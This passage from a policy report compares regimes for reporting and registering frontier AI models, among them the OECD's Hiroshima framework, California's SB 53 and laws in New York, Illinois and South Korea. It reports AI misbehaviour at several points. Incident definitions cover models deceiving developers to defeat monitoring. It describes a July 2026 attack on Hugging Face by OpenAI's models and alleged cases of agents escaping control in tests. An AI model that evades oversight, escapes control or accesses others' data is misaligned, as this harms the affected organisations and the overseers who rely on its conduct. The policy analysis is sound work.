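No Chinese company has filed a report. The OECD's rules require a participating organisation to be based in a country that belongs to the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI, or that has formally adopted the OECD's recommendation on AI. China is not an OECD member and does not appear to meet either of the other conditions, so its developers probably could not take part. The rules also exclude organisations from some countries that support the Hiroshima process. Bogen and colleagues counted 13 such countries, including Indonesia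 and the United Arab Emirates, though the position of three EU members among them was uncertain.

Many of the organizations that file reports are not frontier developers. The 2026 list includes the Paris transport operator RATP, a Korean school and several small consultancies. France, which held the G7 presidency that year, accounted for ten of the 35 reports, up from none in 2025.

#### How often they renew

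Participants are supposed to complete the form at least once every 12 months. Sixteen of the 25 organisations that filed in 2025 had filed again by the end of November 2026. The other nine, including Amazon and the Japanese technology company SoftBank, were overdue.

Publication can also lag. The OECD published 31 of the 2026 reports on 2 October, although it assigned about half of them to the second quarter. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI therefore each went nearly 18 months between public reports. During that time, Anthropic's Mythos model caused alarm in the United States, and the OECD listed no new filing from the company.

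The OECD may remove an organisation from its page of recognised participants if the organisation misses the deadline, knowingly gives false information, or acts inconsistently with its report. This is the only penalty in the rules, and it matters only to companies that value the recognition.

### How complete and comparable the answers are

OECD staff check that an organisation is eligible, has answered every question and has provided working links, but they do not check whether its answers are true. The published evaluations have therefore focused more on what organisations wrote, and why, than on whether they did what they described.

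*How are AI developers managing risks?*, by Perset and Fialho Esposito, analysed the first 20 reports for the OECD. According to the OECD's summary, *G7 AI transparency reporting*, larger technology companies paid more attention to risks to society as a whole and had more advanced ways to evaluate them. Developers of highly capable models had set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which they would add safeguards. Companies selling to consumers often published documents about particular models, while those selling to businesses disclosed information mainly through contracts. The summary describes comparability between reports as "sometimes limited".

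Bogen and colleagues, from the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy and Technology, read 24 reports and were more critical. The reports ran from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, ten combined these with details about specific models, and only one wrote mainly about models. Most did not clearly separate measures in use from those they were planning or testing. The reports described safety tests but rarely gave results, such as error rates or benchmark scores.

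According to the study, part of the problem is the wording of the questions. Many ask whether an organisation does something, which invites a general assurance. The study also found that some of the companies with the most resources and public scrutiny gave less detail than others and instead referred readers to documents they had already published.

For *Preliminary Insights and Recommendations for HAIP Reporting Framework* (2025), Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi interviewed staff at 11 of the first 19 organisations to file reports, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Several did not know whether the OECD wanted information about particular models or about the whole company. They also wrote for different readers, some for regulators and others for business customers or the public, so differences between two reports do not necessarily reflect differences in safety practice.

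Some participants objected strongly when the researchers presented a sample ranking of the reports at a meeting in Tokyo. The OECD also met strong opposition to ranking from critics who said it could punish honesty and discourage participation. A registry would not need to rank safety measures, but a column of compute figures would let readers compare companies directly, which the present reports do not.

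### Version 2.0

The OECD released a revised form on 28 May 2026, after a pilot with organisations from seven countries. The OECD (2026) divided the questions by role, so model developers, application builders and companies that use AI no longer have to answer the same ones. It also added questions about AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with some independence.

*Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of what large companies disclose about AI risks, considers the new version an improvement. The OECD replaced open-ended questions with structured ones, which should make answers easier to compare. The OECD asks about systemic risks, with indicative thresholds, and invites organisations to describe uses of their systems that could pose intolerable risk. But organisations still do not have to state which risks they face or which safeguard addresses which risk. Neither the study nor the OECD's announcement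 mentions any new question about training runs or compute.

The revision was mainly meant to attract more kinds of organisation. In its press release, the OECD (2026) emphasised small and medium-sized businesses and a reach "beyond large model developers". More than 50 organisations pledged to use the new form, and about 20 of those had filed by the end of November. Broader participation may spread good practice, but it adds little to a registry of frontier models, because a transport operator or school has no large training runs to report.

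### Alignment with national laws

Some of the companies that Ema and colleagues interviewed hoped that closer links between the OECD form and national laws would streamline their reporting, and participants made a similar request to the OECD. The OECD discussed the subject at a session in New Delhi in February 2026, held with Japan's communications ministry, Microsoft and the Indian technology company Infosys, according to its *Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework*.

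The OECD's reporting framework has no formal connection to the EU's code of practice or to national laws. When the OECD announced version 2.0, it said the framework follows the Hiroshima code and other widely used approaches to risk management, but it did not name the EU code or any national law. The OECD also warns, on the page where it publishes the reports, that taking part "does not constitute compliance with, or equivalence to, other frameworks". A company that files with the OECD therefore still has to notify the AI Office.

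Companies have begun to align the documents themselves. Anthropic's OECD report refers readers to a website that includes *Voluntary Commitments*, which describes a framework the company uses to comply with SB 53 and other rules and lists the Hiroshima code as a related commitment. One safety document can thus support several filings, which saves the company work but adds no facts about individual models.

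### Using the form for a registry

The OECD has much of the administrative structure that a registry would need, including staff who receive reports, an online form, a public website and rules for renewal. By early 2026, 57 countries had joined the group of governments that supports the Hiroshima process. The OECD's reports are public, so confidentiality is no obstacle.

The OECD can also change its form without asking a legislature. It announced a new version in March 2026 and released it in May. If member governments agreed, it could add a short table in which developers listed the models they had released in the past year, with compute figures and dates, and this would take little extra work. The OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* estimates that the whole form takes three to four hours, depending on how easily a company can gather the information. That estimate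 is probably optimistic, since several Japanese companies told Ema and colleagues that coordinating their internal departments was a significant challenge.

However, adding a question would not guarantee a useful answer. Several organisations answered "not applicable" to questions in the first form, and the OECD's staff do not assess the substance of what they receive. Many developers withhold their compute figures from the public, so they might leave such a table incomplete or decline to file. Bogen and colleagues warn that companies may resist closer comparison if it shows where they are weaker than their competitors.

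The annual cycle is another obstacle, because a developer could train and release a model between two reports. Bogen and colleagues suggest tying updates to major events, such as a large jump in capability or a serious incident. The OECD's rules already let it request reports between the annual ones, so it could ask for one after each major release. That would keep a register of released models more current, but the register would still depend on companies' cooperation.

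Advance notice of training is much harder to add. The OECD publishes every report in full and forbids organisations to include confidential information, but companies usually guard their plans for their next large model closely. The OECD may request supporting information that it does not publish, and governments could try to develop this into a confidential channel. That channel would lose the advantage of open reports and raise the same questions about secrecy and access as national filings, and companies would have no legal duty to file.

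The OECD is therefore a plausible host for a public register of released models, but its current reports contain little of the data such a register would need. Governments would gain more if the OECD collected a few facts about each model, using mandatory national filings where the law allows, than if it asked companies for longer descriptions of their policies.

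## California's SB 53, September 2025 to December 2026

The OECD depends on companies' cooperation, but California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires developers to publish a document about each frontier model they release. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025 and presented it as a blueprint for other states, according to FPF's *California's SB 53*. Developers must also file confidential reports with the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), but they do not have to tell anyone that they are training a model.

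Accounts differ on when the law took effect, and *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025) gives no start date for its main duties. According to the bill-tracking site GovBuddy, most California bills take effect on 1 January of the year after signing unless they set another date. The law firm Goodwin (2025) accordingly gives 1 January 2026 for SB 53. The bill also mentions 1 January 2027, but that date concerns reports by state agencies.

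### Who has to file, and what

SB 53 defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. A company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts training a model on which it intends to use that much compute. It is a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

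The developers below the revenue threshold are likely to be well-funded start-ups. A training run of 10^26 operations costs roughly $70 million, which a company can raise from investors before it has many customers. The definitions do not depend on where a company is based or where it trains its models.

| Document | Which frontier developers | When | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency report | All, with more detail from large ones | By the time of release | The public |
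| Incident report | All | Within 15 days of discovery, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Cal OES, or another suitable authority in urgent cases |
| Safety framework | Large only | Reviewed every year, with material changes published within 30 days | The public |
| Summary of risks from internal use | Large only | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | Cal OES, in confidence |

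All frontier developers also may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk or punish safety staff who report serious dangers. But the law's civil penalty, up to $1 million per violation, applies only to large developers. A start-up that released a frontier model without a transparency report would break the law but would not face that penalty.

A $1 million fine is small for a large company. A company with annual revenue of $50 billion takes in that much in about ten minutes, and the EU could fine it up to $1.5 billion.

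### The published documents

A large developer explains in its safety framework how it manages catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading its developer's or user's control, or carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as theft or murder without meaningful human oversight.

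The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the company decides whether a model's abilities are dangerous, how it uses outside assessors and how it protects unreleased weights. The company must follow its own framework, and the Attorney General can seek a penalty if it does not. However, the law does not set the level of safety a framework must achieve. According to an analysis for a California Assembly committee, developers only had to explain "whether and how" they assess and manage catastrophic risks.

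The transparency report is more useful for a registry because it covers a particular model. Every frontier developer must give its website, contact details, the model's release date, the languages and types of output it supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions on use. Large developers must also summarize their risk assessments, the results and the role of outside evaluators. Companies can put all this in a system card, which many already publish.

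A registry could therefore obtain the developer, the model's name and its release date. It would lack the compute figure, the training dates and the country where the model was trained. Staff could not assume that a model with a system card had crossed the 10^26 threshold, since a company may also publish one for a smaller model.

The number of reports would also differ from the number of training runs. California requires a new report for a "substantially modified version" of a model, and the developer's framework explains how the developer decides that a change is substantial. Since one EU notice covers a model and its later versions, a registry that combined the two sources might have to attach several California reports to a single notice.

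### No notice of a training run

SB 53 does not require developers to announce a training run, before or after it starts. The public may first learn of a frontier model when it is released. Suppose a large developer begins training in January, finishes in June, uses the model internally until November and then sells access to it. The EU's AI Office should have a notice by about the start of the run, but the public in California would not get the transparency report until November. Letting outside specialists test the model in the meantime would not make the report due sooner, because the law does not count access given mainly for evaluation as a release.

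Cal OES might learn of the model a few months earlier, through a summary of the risks from internal use. The legislature required these summaries because a model can cause harm inside the company that built it, for example by evading the company's oversight. But a company can propose any reasonable schedule for the summaries, and has to summarise only the assessments it has made. The law does not require a summary to name the model or give its compute. It also defines a frontier model by the compute already used, so a model halfway through its training is probably not yet covered.

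Start-ups below the revenue line do not send these summaries. If one of them trained a frontier model and kept it for its own use, California might never learn that the model existed unless it caused a reportable incident.

### Incident reports

The law lists four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or injury
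- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model's use of deception to defeat its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

Deception by a model is the only kind of incident that can be reportable before anyone is harmed. The state's form must include fields for the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use of a model. Cal OES may ask for more, but the law does not require the model's name. A registry would need that name to link the report to an entry.

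A developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. That authority need not be Cal OES, so the office that holds California's other filings may not learn of the risk first.

#### Accepting a federal standard instead

Cal OES can let developers meet a federal standard for incident reporting in place of California's. It must first adopt a regulation designating the federal law, regulation or guidance document that sets the standard. That standard must be at least substantially equivalent to the state's requirements and aim to assess, detect or reduce catastrophic risk, but it does not have to require reports to California.

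A developer uses this route by declaring its intent to Cal OES. It then complies with the state's incident rules by meeting the federal standard, and failing to meet that standard violates SB 53. This could make voluntary federal guidance binding on a company that chose it. If the federal standard later becomes too weak, Cal OES must withdraw the designation.

The clause covers only incident reporting, so developers would still have to publish frameworks and transparency reports and send Cal OES their summaries of internal risk. Only federal standards qualify, so a company could not substitute the incident report it sends to the EU's AI Office. A designation would matter for a registry because some incident reports would go to the federal government instead of to California.

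### Yearly reviews

By 1 January 2027, and every year after, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. It must consider thresholds in international standards and federal law, whether companies can tell before training if the law will cover them, and whether outsiders can check if a company is covered. An international registry would benefit from definitions that met these criteria.

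However, the department can only advise. Unlike the European Commission, it cannot change the threshold itself, so the legislature would have to pass a bill.

From 2027, Cal OES must report each year on the incidents it has reviewed, and the Attorney General must report each year on disclosures by employees. Both must anonymise and aggregate the information. Readers may learn how many incidents developers reported, but they will not be able to match an incident to a model.

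### The first year

Cal OES set up a secure online portal for incident reports and summaries of internal risk. Its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page describes the portal but does not give the number of filings, and the first annual report is not yet due. Most of the filings known to outsiders are ones that companies published themselves, such as Anthropic's safety framework and the safety report OpenAI released with its model GPT-5.3-Codex.

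That model led to the first prominent allegation of a breach. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI had released it without safeguards that the company's own framework required for models with high cybersecurity risk. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". The dispute illustrates a weakness of holding companies to promises they write themselves, since vague promises are harder to break.

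The July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models tested the law more seriously. The state said the attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Hugging Face found that the models had accessed five customer datasets, far short of the deaths, injuries or billion dollars of damage in the law's definitions. The provision on deception comes closest to applying, because the models were taking a cybersecurity test rather than one designed to provoke deception. But a regulator would have to show that the models had deceived OpenAI and that their behaviour materially increased catastrophic risk.

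In August OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models in training or evaluation (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Developers would have to monitor these models for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. OpenAI had opposed the law before it passed, and was the first major developer to ask for changes. Its proposal would have closed part of the gap in incident reporting, but the published outline did not include a requirement for developers to give notice of a training run.

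California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation and subpoenaed OpenAI on 30 September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). Bonta sued the company on 16 November. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) describes a case based on the state's Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance, both separate from SB 53. Bonta is seeking civil penalties of $2,500 per violation, any profits from the alleged violations and an order to change the company's practices.

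According to Xinhua, the complaint alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 cases of agents escaping its control in tests but had disclosed only 27 to the public. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit seemed to single the company out over a problem every major AI lab had identified, and he pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published since the attack (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The court has not ruled on the allegations. If the figures are right, the state learned through one investigation of more than 50 cases that OpenAI had not made public.

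### Trust and verification

Bonta had to rely on an investigation partly because SB 53 gives officials few ways to check what companies write. Cal OES must review incident reports, and employees can report violations to the Attorney General. Companies that redact a published document must explain why and keep the full version for five years. But the law does not authorise any agency to test a model or order an audit. A large developer must describe its approach to using outside assessors, and could apparently comply by saying that it uses them very little.

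Critics made this argument from the start. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reported that technology industry lobbying had weakened the bill. Two months later, in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) argued against copying SB 53 into federal law. ARI called for a duty not to release models that pose unreasonable catastrophic risks, and for agencies that can set and enforce standards. It also thought the law was hard to keep up to date. That objection applies more to a federal copy than to SB 53 itself, since California's legislature passes hundreds of substantive bills a year.

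The main defence of SB 53 is that officials do not yet know enough to write good safety standards. Newsom's expert group set out the approach in 2025 and called it "trust but verify" (Bommasani and colleagues, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*). *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, argues that governments may lock in rules that do not work if they act too early, but leave the public exposed if they wait. SB 53 is meant to ease this problem by making companies, which have most of the expertise, disclose what they do and why, so that later laws can rest on evidence.

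The Carnegie writers know the subject well, and one has since moved to Cal OES and another to Anthropic, both of which have a stake in it. They consider several basic questions unsettled, including which companies the law should cover, how detailed frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports by urgency. They also accept that California has to strengthen independent evaluation and make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. They therefore disagree with the critics mostly about whether disclosure was a sensible first step.

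The July attack weakens the defence somewhat, because the law was meant to produce evidence about dangerous models but did not require a report on one of the clearest cases so far. Better implementation could not have fixed this, because the statute itself defines an incident.

### Proposals for 2027

California has slowly begun to add the missing verification. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) describes two 2026 laws on AI auditors. SB 813 lets the state approve independent organisations to assess AI systems, with criteria due by May 2027. AB 1405 creates a compulsory register of AI auditors from 2029. The register will list auditors, not models, and neither law requires developers to undergo an audit.

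Newsom also signed an executive order on 18 September 2026 telling agencies to speed up this work and recommend stronger rules. The order revived parts of SB 1047, a stricter bill that Newsom had vetoed two years earlier, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

The resulting recommendations appeared on 18 November. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), they would have the state set baseline safety standards and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. Developers would have to report more kinds of incident, and the state could order the emergency shutdown of a dangerous model and limit the use of AI to design its own successors.

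Most of these proposals would need legislation. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to act quickly after taking office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). A law passed in 2027 would normally take effect in January 2028, unless two-thirds of legislators agree to treat the bill as urgent.

With independent testing during training, at least one party outside the company would know about the run. To supply an international registry, California would also have to require the developer or the tester to notify the state. The Governor's summary mentions no such requirement.

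## New York, Illinois and South Korea, December 2025 to December 2026

New York and Illinois have copied most of the wording of California's SB 53, and South Korea uses the same compute threshold of 10^26 operations. South Korea's law has been in force since January 2026, and the New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027. None of these three laws requires a developer to announce a training run, but New York and Illinois, unlike California, will keep public lists of large frontier developers.

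### New York before and after amendment

The New York legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, three months before California enacted SB 53. The law firm Davis Polk explains that Governor Kathy Hochul approved it on 19 December on condition that the legislature bring it closer to California's law. Hochul signed the resulting amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) by the law firm Wiley.

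The amendment replaced the whole text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. The table compares the bill as passed (2025) with the final version.

| | Passed in June 2025 | Amended in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Covered models | More than 10^26 operations and over $100 million in compute costs, plus some smaller models copied from these | More than 10^26 operations |
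| Covered developers | Those that had spent over $100 million in total on training frontier models | All frontier developers, with more duties for those with revenue above $500 million |
| Incident deadline | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| Recipient | Attorney General and the state's homeland security division | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
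| Disclosure statement | None | Required from large frontier developers |
| Highest penalty | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million |

The June text already included the figure of 10^26 operations and the 72-hour deadline. Hochul's signing memo, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), nevertheless listed incident reports within 72 hours among the agreed additions.

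The amendment removed the cost test. At the rental prices cited earlier, $100 million pays for about 1.4 × 10^26 operations, so the original bill would not have covered a model trained with just over 10^26. As computing became cheaper, the cost test would have exempted larger and larger models. The amended law covers these models, and a company can tell whether it is covered without estimating market prices.

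But the amendment also dropped a clause on distillation, in which a developer uses a large model, or its output, to train a smaller one with similar abilities. The June text covered a distilled model if its own compute cost more than $5 million, or roughly 7 × 10^24 operations at the same prices, which is below even the EU's threshold. The clause was New York's only means of covering small models that get their abilities from frontier models.

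#### A narrower definition of an incident

New York kept its short deadline but adopted California's definition of an incident. Under the June text, reportable events included a model acting on its own "other than at the request of a user", the escape of its weights and a critical failure of technical controls. Such an event was reportable even if nobody was hurt, provided it gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of very serious harm. The amended law, like SB 53, requires actual harm unless a model has deceived its developer.

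The difference would have mattered for the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which California found not reportable. The models' conduct fits the June text's description of unrequested behaviour fairly well, but OpenAI could still have disputed whether the attack showed an increased risk of at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage. Under the amended definition, New York would face the same obstacle as California.

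#### A register of developers

The amended law forbids a large frontier developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement. The company must give its business names, its main address and New York offices, its principal owners and three contacts. It must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the information changes materially or the model changes owner. Large developers share the office's costs, and a company that fails to file can be fined $1,000 a day.

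The office must publish a list of the companies that have filed. Because the duty to file covers models developed or used in New York, the list should include most large companies that sell frontier models in the United States. An international registry could use it to check developers' legal names. The list will not show which models a company has trained, and start-ups below the revenue threshold do not have to file.

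New York could collect more information without new legislation. The law lets the office decide what the statement must contain and consider further reporting requirements that would promote safety and transparency. The office might therefore ask for model names and compute figures, although a developer could argue that requiring advance notice of training goes beyond a law that mainly covers published documents and incidents.

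An earlier print of New York's bill, published by the New York State Senate, would have required something close to advance notice. A company training the model that would first make it a large developer would have had to send the homeland security division a redacted safety protocol before training started. Established developers would not have had to do this for later models, so the state would have learned of new entrants but not of each large training run. Legislators removed the clause before passing the bill.

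### Illinois and the compulsory audit

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on 6 July 2026. The act uses California's definitions of a frontier model and a large frontier developer, and New York's 72-hour deadline. Incident reports go to both the Attorney General and the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security. The emergency agency also receives summaries of risks from internal use, as Cal OES does in California.

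Illinois adopted New York's disclosure statement too, but requires companies to renew it every year. A company that operates in both states will therefore file nearly the same facts about its owners and offices on two schedules.

Under the enacted text, the Illinois law takes effect on 1 January 2027, including its requirements for a disclosure statement and incident reports. Only the duties to publish a safety framework and undergo an audit start in 2028. This differs from a report in the Daily Herald, an Illinois newspaper, that lawmakers had moved the effective date from 2027 to 2028.

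#### What the auditor checks

From 2028, every large frontier developer must hire an outside auditor each year to check whether it complied with the law's rules on frameworks, transparency reports and internal risk summaries. DLA Piper (2026) notes that no other AI law in the United States requires an outside audit. The auditor and the developer must not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee must not depend on the result.

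The company must give the auditor all the materials reasonably needed, including unredacted versions of its published documents. It may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may forbid copying. The auditor's report must state whether the company substantially complied, explain any material deviations and assess the company's internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company publishes a summary and a redacted copy, and sends the redacted copy to the emergency agency and the Attorney General.

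Auditing partly addresses the complaint that SB 53 leaves officials to trust what companies write, because an auditor can compare a company's published promises with its internal records. But the company still writes its own framework, so it could pass the audit by following a weak one.

The audit could also help a registry. To confirm that a company had published a transparency report for every frontier model it released, an auditor would presumably need a list of the company's models and their training compute. The law does not require the auditor to include that list in the audit report. If Illinois added that requirement, independent auditors would check some of the facts that a registry needs, though only once a year and mostly after release.

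Illinois also took a small step towards a common format by requiring large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments in machine-readable form. The requirement does not cover the model's release date or the developer's contact details, which would be more useful to a registry. The law also does not set standard fields, so two companies could both comply with files that software cannot easily combine.

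### South Korea's safety duties

South Korea's AI Basic Act and its implementing decree took effect on 22 January 2026. The act also regulates generative AI and AI used in sensitive fields, but its rules for "high-performance AI" are the ones that concern frontier models. Officials called these legal safety duties a world first, according to Jie (2026) in *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*, although the EU's duties for models with systemic risk had already applied for more than five months when the act took effect.

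Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) puts the decree's threshold at 10^26 or more operations of cumulative training compute. The science ministry considered the American figure when it chose this number. To fall under the Korean duty, a model must also meet two other conditions, which the Business Software Alliance (BSA, 2026), a trade association whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, sets out in its comments to the ministry. The AI must use the most advanced technology, and it must risk broad and serious effects on people's lives, physical safety or basic rights.

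A developer in California can count operations to establish that its model is covered. In South Korea it also has to judge the model's technology and risks, and two developers with similar models might reach different conclusions. If a model above 10^26 operations were missing from the Korean records, a registry's staff could not tell whether the developer had broken the law or had concluded that the model did not meet the other conditions.

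#### What goes to the ministry

Under Article 32 of the act, a company must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the AI's life cycle, set up a system for monitoring and responding to safety incidents, and submit the results to the Minister of Science and ICT. These risk reports would be filed centrally with a national ministry, which is an advantage over the American states, but they do not give notice that a training run is planned.

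The ministry's more detailed notice on how companies should comply was still a draft when BSA commented on 24 August 2026. It would require a company to report an incident within 24 hours of learning of it. The company would then have to report on its first response within seven days of that initial report, and on causes, damage and prevention within 15 days of the initial report.

BSA considers these deadlines too short and asked the ministry to align the first one with the longer periods in the EU and California. BSA also objected to a rule for companies that modify someone else's AI. If a modification made the AI subject to Article 32, the modifying company would have to manage risks from the whole life cycle, including training it had not carried out and might know little about. The original developer might have no duty, because its model was below the threshold.

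These rules may change again. In March 2026, two months after the law took effect, the ministry set up a study group to consider improvements. BSA, which takes part, expects the group to examine whether cumulative compute is still a suitable test and whether the duty should apply to models or to the systems built from them. BSA asked the ministry to postpone the notice until the group finished. South Korea has already revised the decree once, in July 2026. According to MLex's *South Korea approves revised enforcement decree for Basic AI Act* (2026), the changes concerned matters such as public procurement and support for start-ups. In August, BSA still gave the threshold as 10^26 operations.

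Companies also face little risk of fines at first. The ministry said in September 2025 that it would defer fines for at least a year, according to Asia Business Daily's *OpenAI and Google Must Appoint Local Representatives*. *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management* (Yoo, 2025) reports that in December the ministry rejected calls to suspend the duties themselves but confirmed a temporary suspension of fines. A year from the law's start runs to 22 January 2027, so the ministry has had to rely on cooperation throughout 2026.

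### Common wording, separate offices

*Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026), from the GW Regulatory Studies Center, reports that American states have introduced nearly 1,200 AI bills and enacted about 150. Given that volume, the agreement among the three frontier laws is striking, and the centre's commentary describes them as apparently "an intentionally coordinated set". Legislators reached this agreement without a treaty or joint institution. Illinois even closely modelled its audit clause on one that New York had rejected, from the earlier print of the RAISE bill.

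Because the later laws copied earlier ones, all three states ask for the same basic items in a transparency report and accept a system card that contains them. A company can therefore satisfy three laws with one public document. The second and third laws would add no new facts about the model to a registry, but they give two more attorneys general a reason to make sure that large developers publish the document.

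Because New York and Illinois copied text from California's law, their incident forms must contain the same four fields as California's, none of which is the model's name. If one incident led to reports in all three states, officials might have to compare dates and descriptions to work out that the reports were about the same event.

| Law | Who receives incident reports | Usual deadline |
|---|---|---|
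| California | Cal OES | 15 days after discovery |
| New York | Office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours after determining, or having reason to believe, that an incident occurred |
| Illinois | Emergency agency and Attorney General | 72 hours after having reason to believe that an incident occurred |
| South Korea (draft notice) | Science ministry | 24 hours after learning of it, with two later reports |

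An incident that met all four definitions would have to be reported to five offices. A large developer might also have to send three states quarterly summaries of internal risks, a total of 12 a year, unless it arranged other schedules. Legislators can copy a definition on their own, but several governments would have to agree before one office could receive filings for all of them.

The states have tried to reduce duplication by accepting federal standards, but on different terms. California and New York would let a designated federal standard replace only their rules on incident reports, and New York would still require a copy of each report. Illinois would let a federal standard replace its whole law if the standard also required outside audits. None of the three states provides for accepting a filing made to the EU or South Korea.

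The states' definitions may also diverge. New York and Illinois wrote California's definitions into their own laws instead of referring to them, so a change in California would not carry over. If California raised its threshold after a yearly review, a company might have to publish a report in New York and Illinois for a model that California no longer covered.

Copying can also spread stronger rules, as it did when Illinois adopted New York's disclosure statement. But CSIS finds that the states' strictest proposals have mostly failed, while milder ones close to existing industry practice have become law. The provisions New York dropped included advance notice of training. If a state enacted this requirement, others could copy its text, but a registry would still require those states to agree on where the notices should go.

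## Voluntary federal review and draft federal law in the United States, 2026

Since President Trump ended mandatory federal reporting in January 2025, federal officials have relied on developers to show them new models voluntarily. By the end of September 2026, the government had three such arrangements, each with its own participants and its own criteria for which models to include. Members of Congress have proposed a law that would restore mandatory federal filings and override the state laws, which now impose the only binding filing duties in the country.

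### CAISI's testing agreements

The oldest arrangement is a set of agreements between AI companies and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the Commerce Department. Since 2024, CAISI has tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic before release. In May 2026 it announced similar agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, according to Claims Journal's *Google, Microsoft to Give US Agency Early Access to AI Models* (2026). CAISI's testers assess what a model can do and help the company make it more secure. They had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026.

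CAISI tests models under agreements with their developers, and no legal threshold triggers a test. The terms can change, as they did when OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated theirs to fit the administration's AI Action Plan. No statute requires a company to sign, or CAISI to publish a list of the models it has tested. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick created CAISI, as the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* explains, so a later secretary could presumably reorganise or close it.

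The agreements give one federal office an early look at models from five leading developers. But officials could not build a register from a count of evaluations, because they may test several versions of one model or one version several times.

### The order of June 2026

Trump created a second route on 2 June 2026. His order, published by the White House as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to design a voluntary framework with developers. It gave the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, only a consulting role.

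Under the order's framework, developers would be able to ask the government whether a model still in development counted as a "covered frontier model". If it did, they could give officials access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", which may happen some time before the public release. Developers could help choose these partners, who would use the model early to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. An earlier version of the order had a 90-day review, according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026).

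The order does not bind developers, so a company can decline to take part. Trump expressly ruled out using it to create a compulsory licence or clearance for new models. For companies that do take part, "up to 30 days" sets a maximum but no minimum.

On 3 August, two days after the deadline, a White House official confirmed that the framework was final but did not describe its contents (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, 2026). Four days later, many details were still confidential (Tucker, *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors*, 2026). On 9 September, advocacy groups asked Trump to publish the framework, arguing that a framework for reviewing frontier models must be public (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

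For at least five weeks, outsiders could not read the terms on which the government was reviewing models. The order referred only to "the Federal Government", so a foreign official could not have learned from it which agency held a developer's information.

### A classified threshold

The order contains no compute threshold. The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, decides how capable a model must be to count as covered. The agencies measure capability with classified tests of the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, and they may share the results with developers and researchers where appropriate.

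This avoids one weakness of compute thresholds. A model trained with 5 × 10^24 operations, below both the EU's and the American states' thresholds, could be covered if it was unusually good at breaking into computers. But a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations might not be covered if its developer had removed hacking material from the training data, or if its main danger was that it could help someone make a biological weapon.

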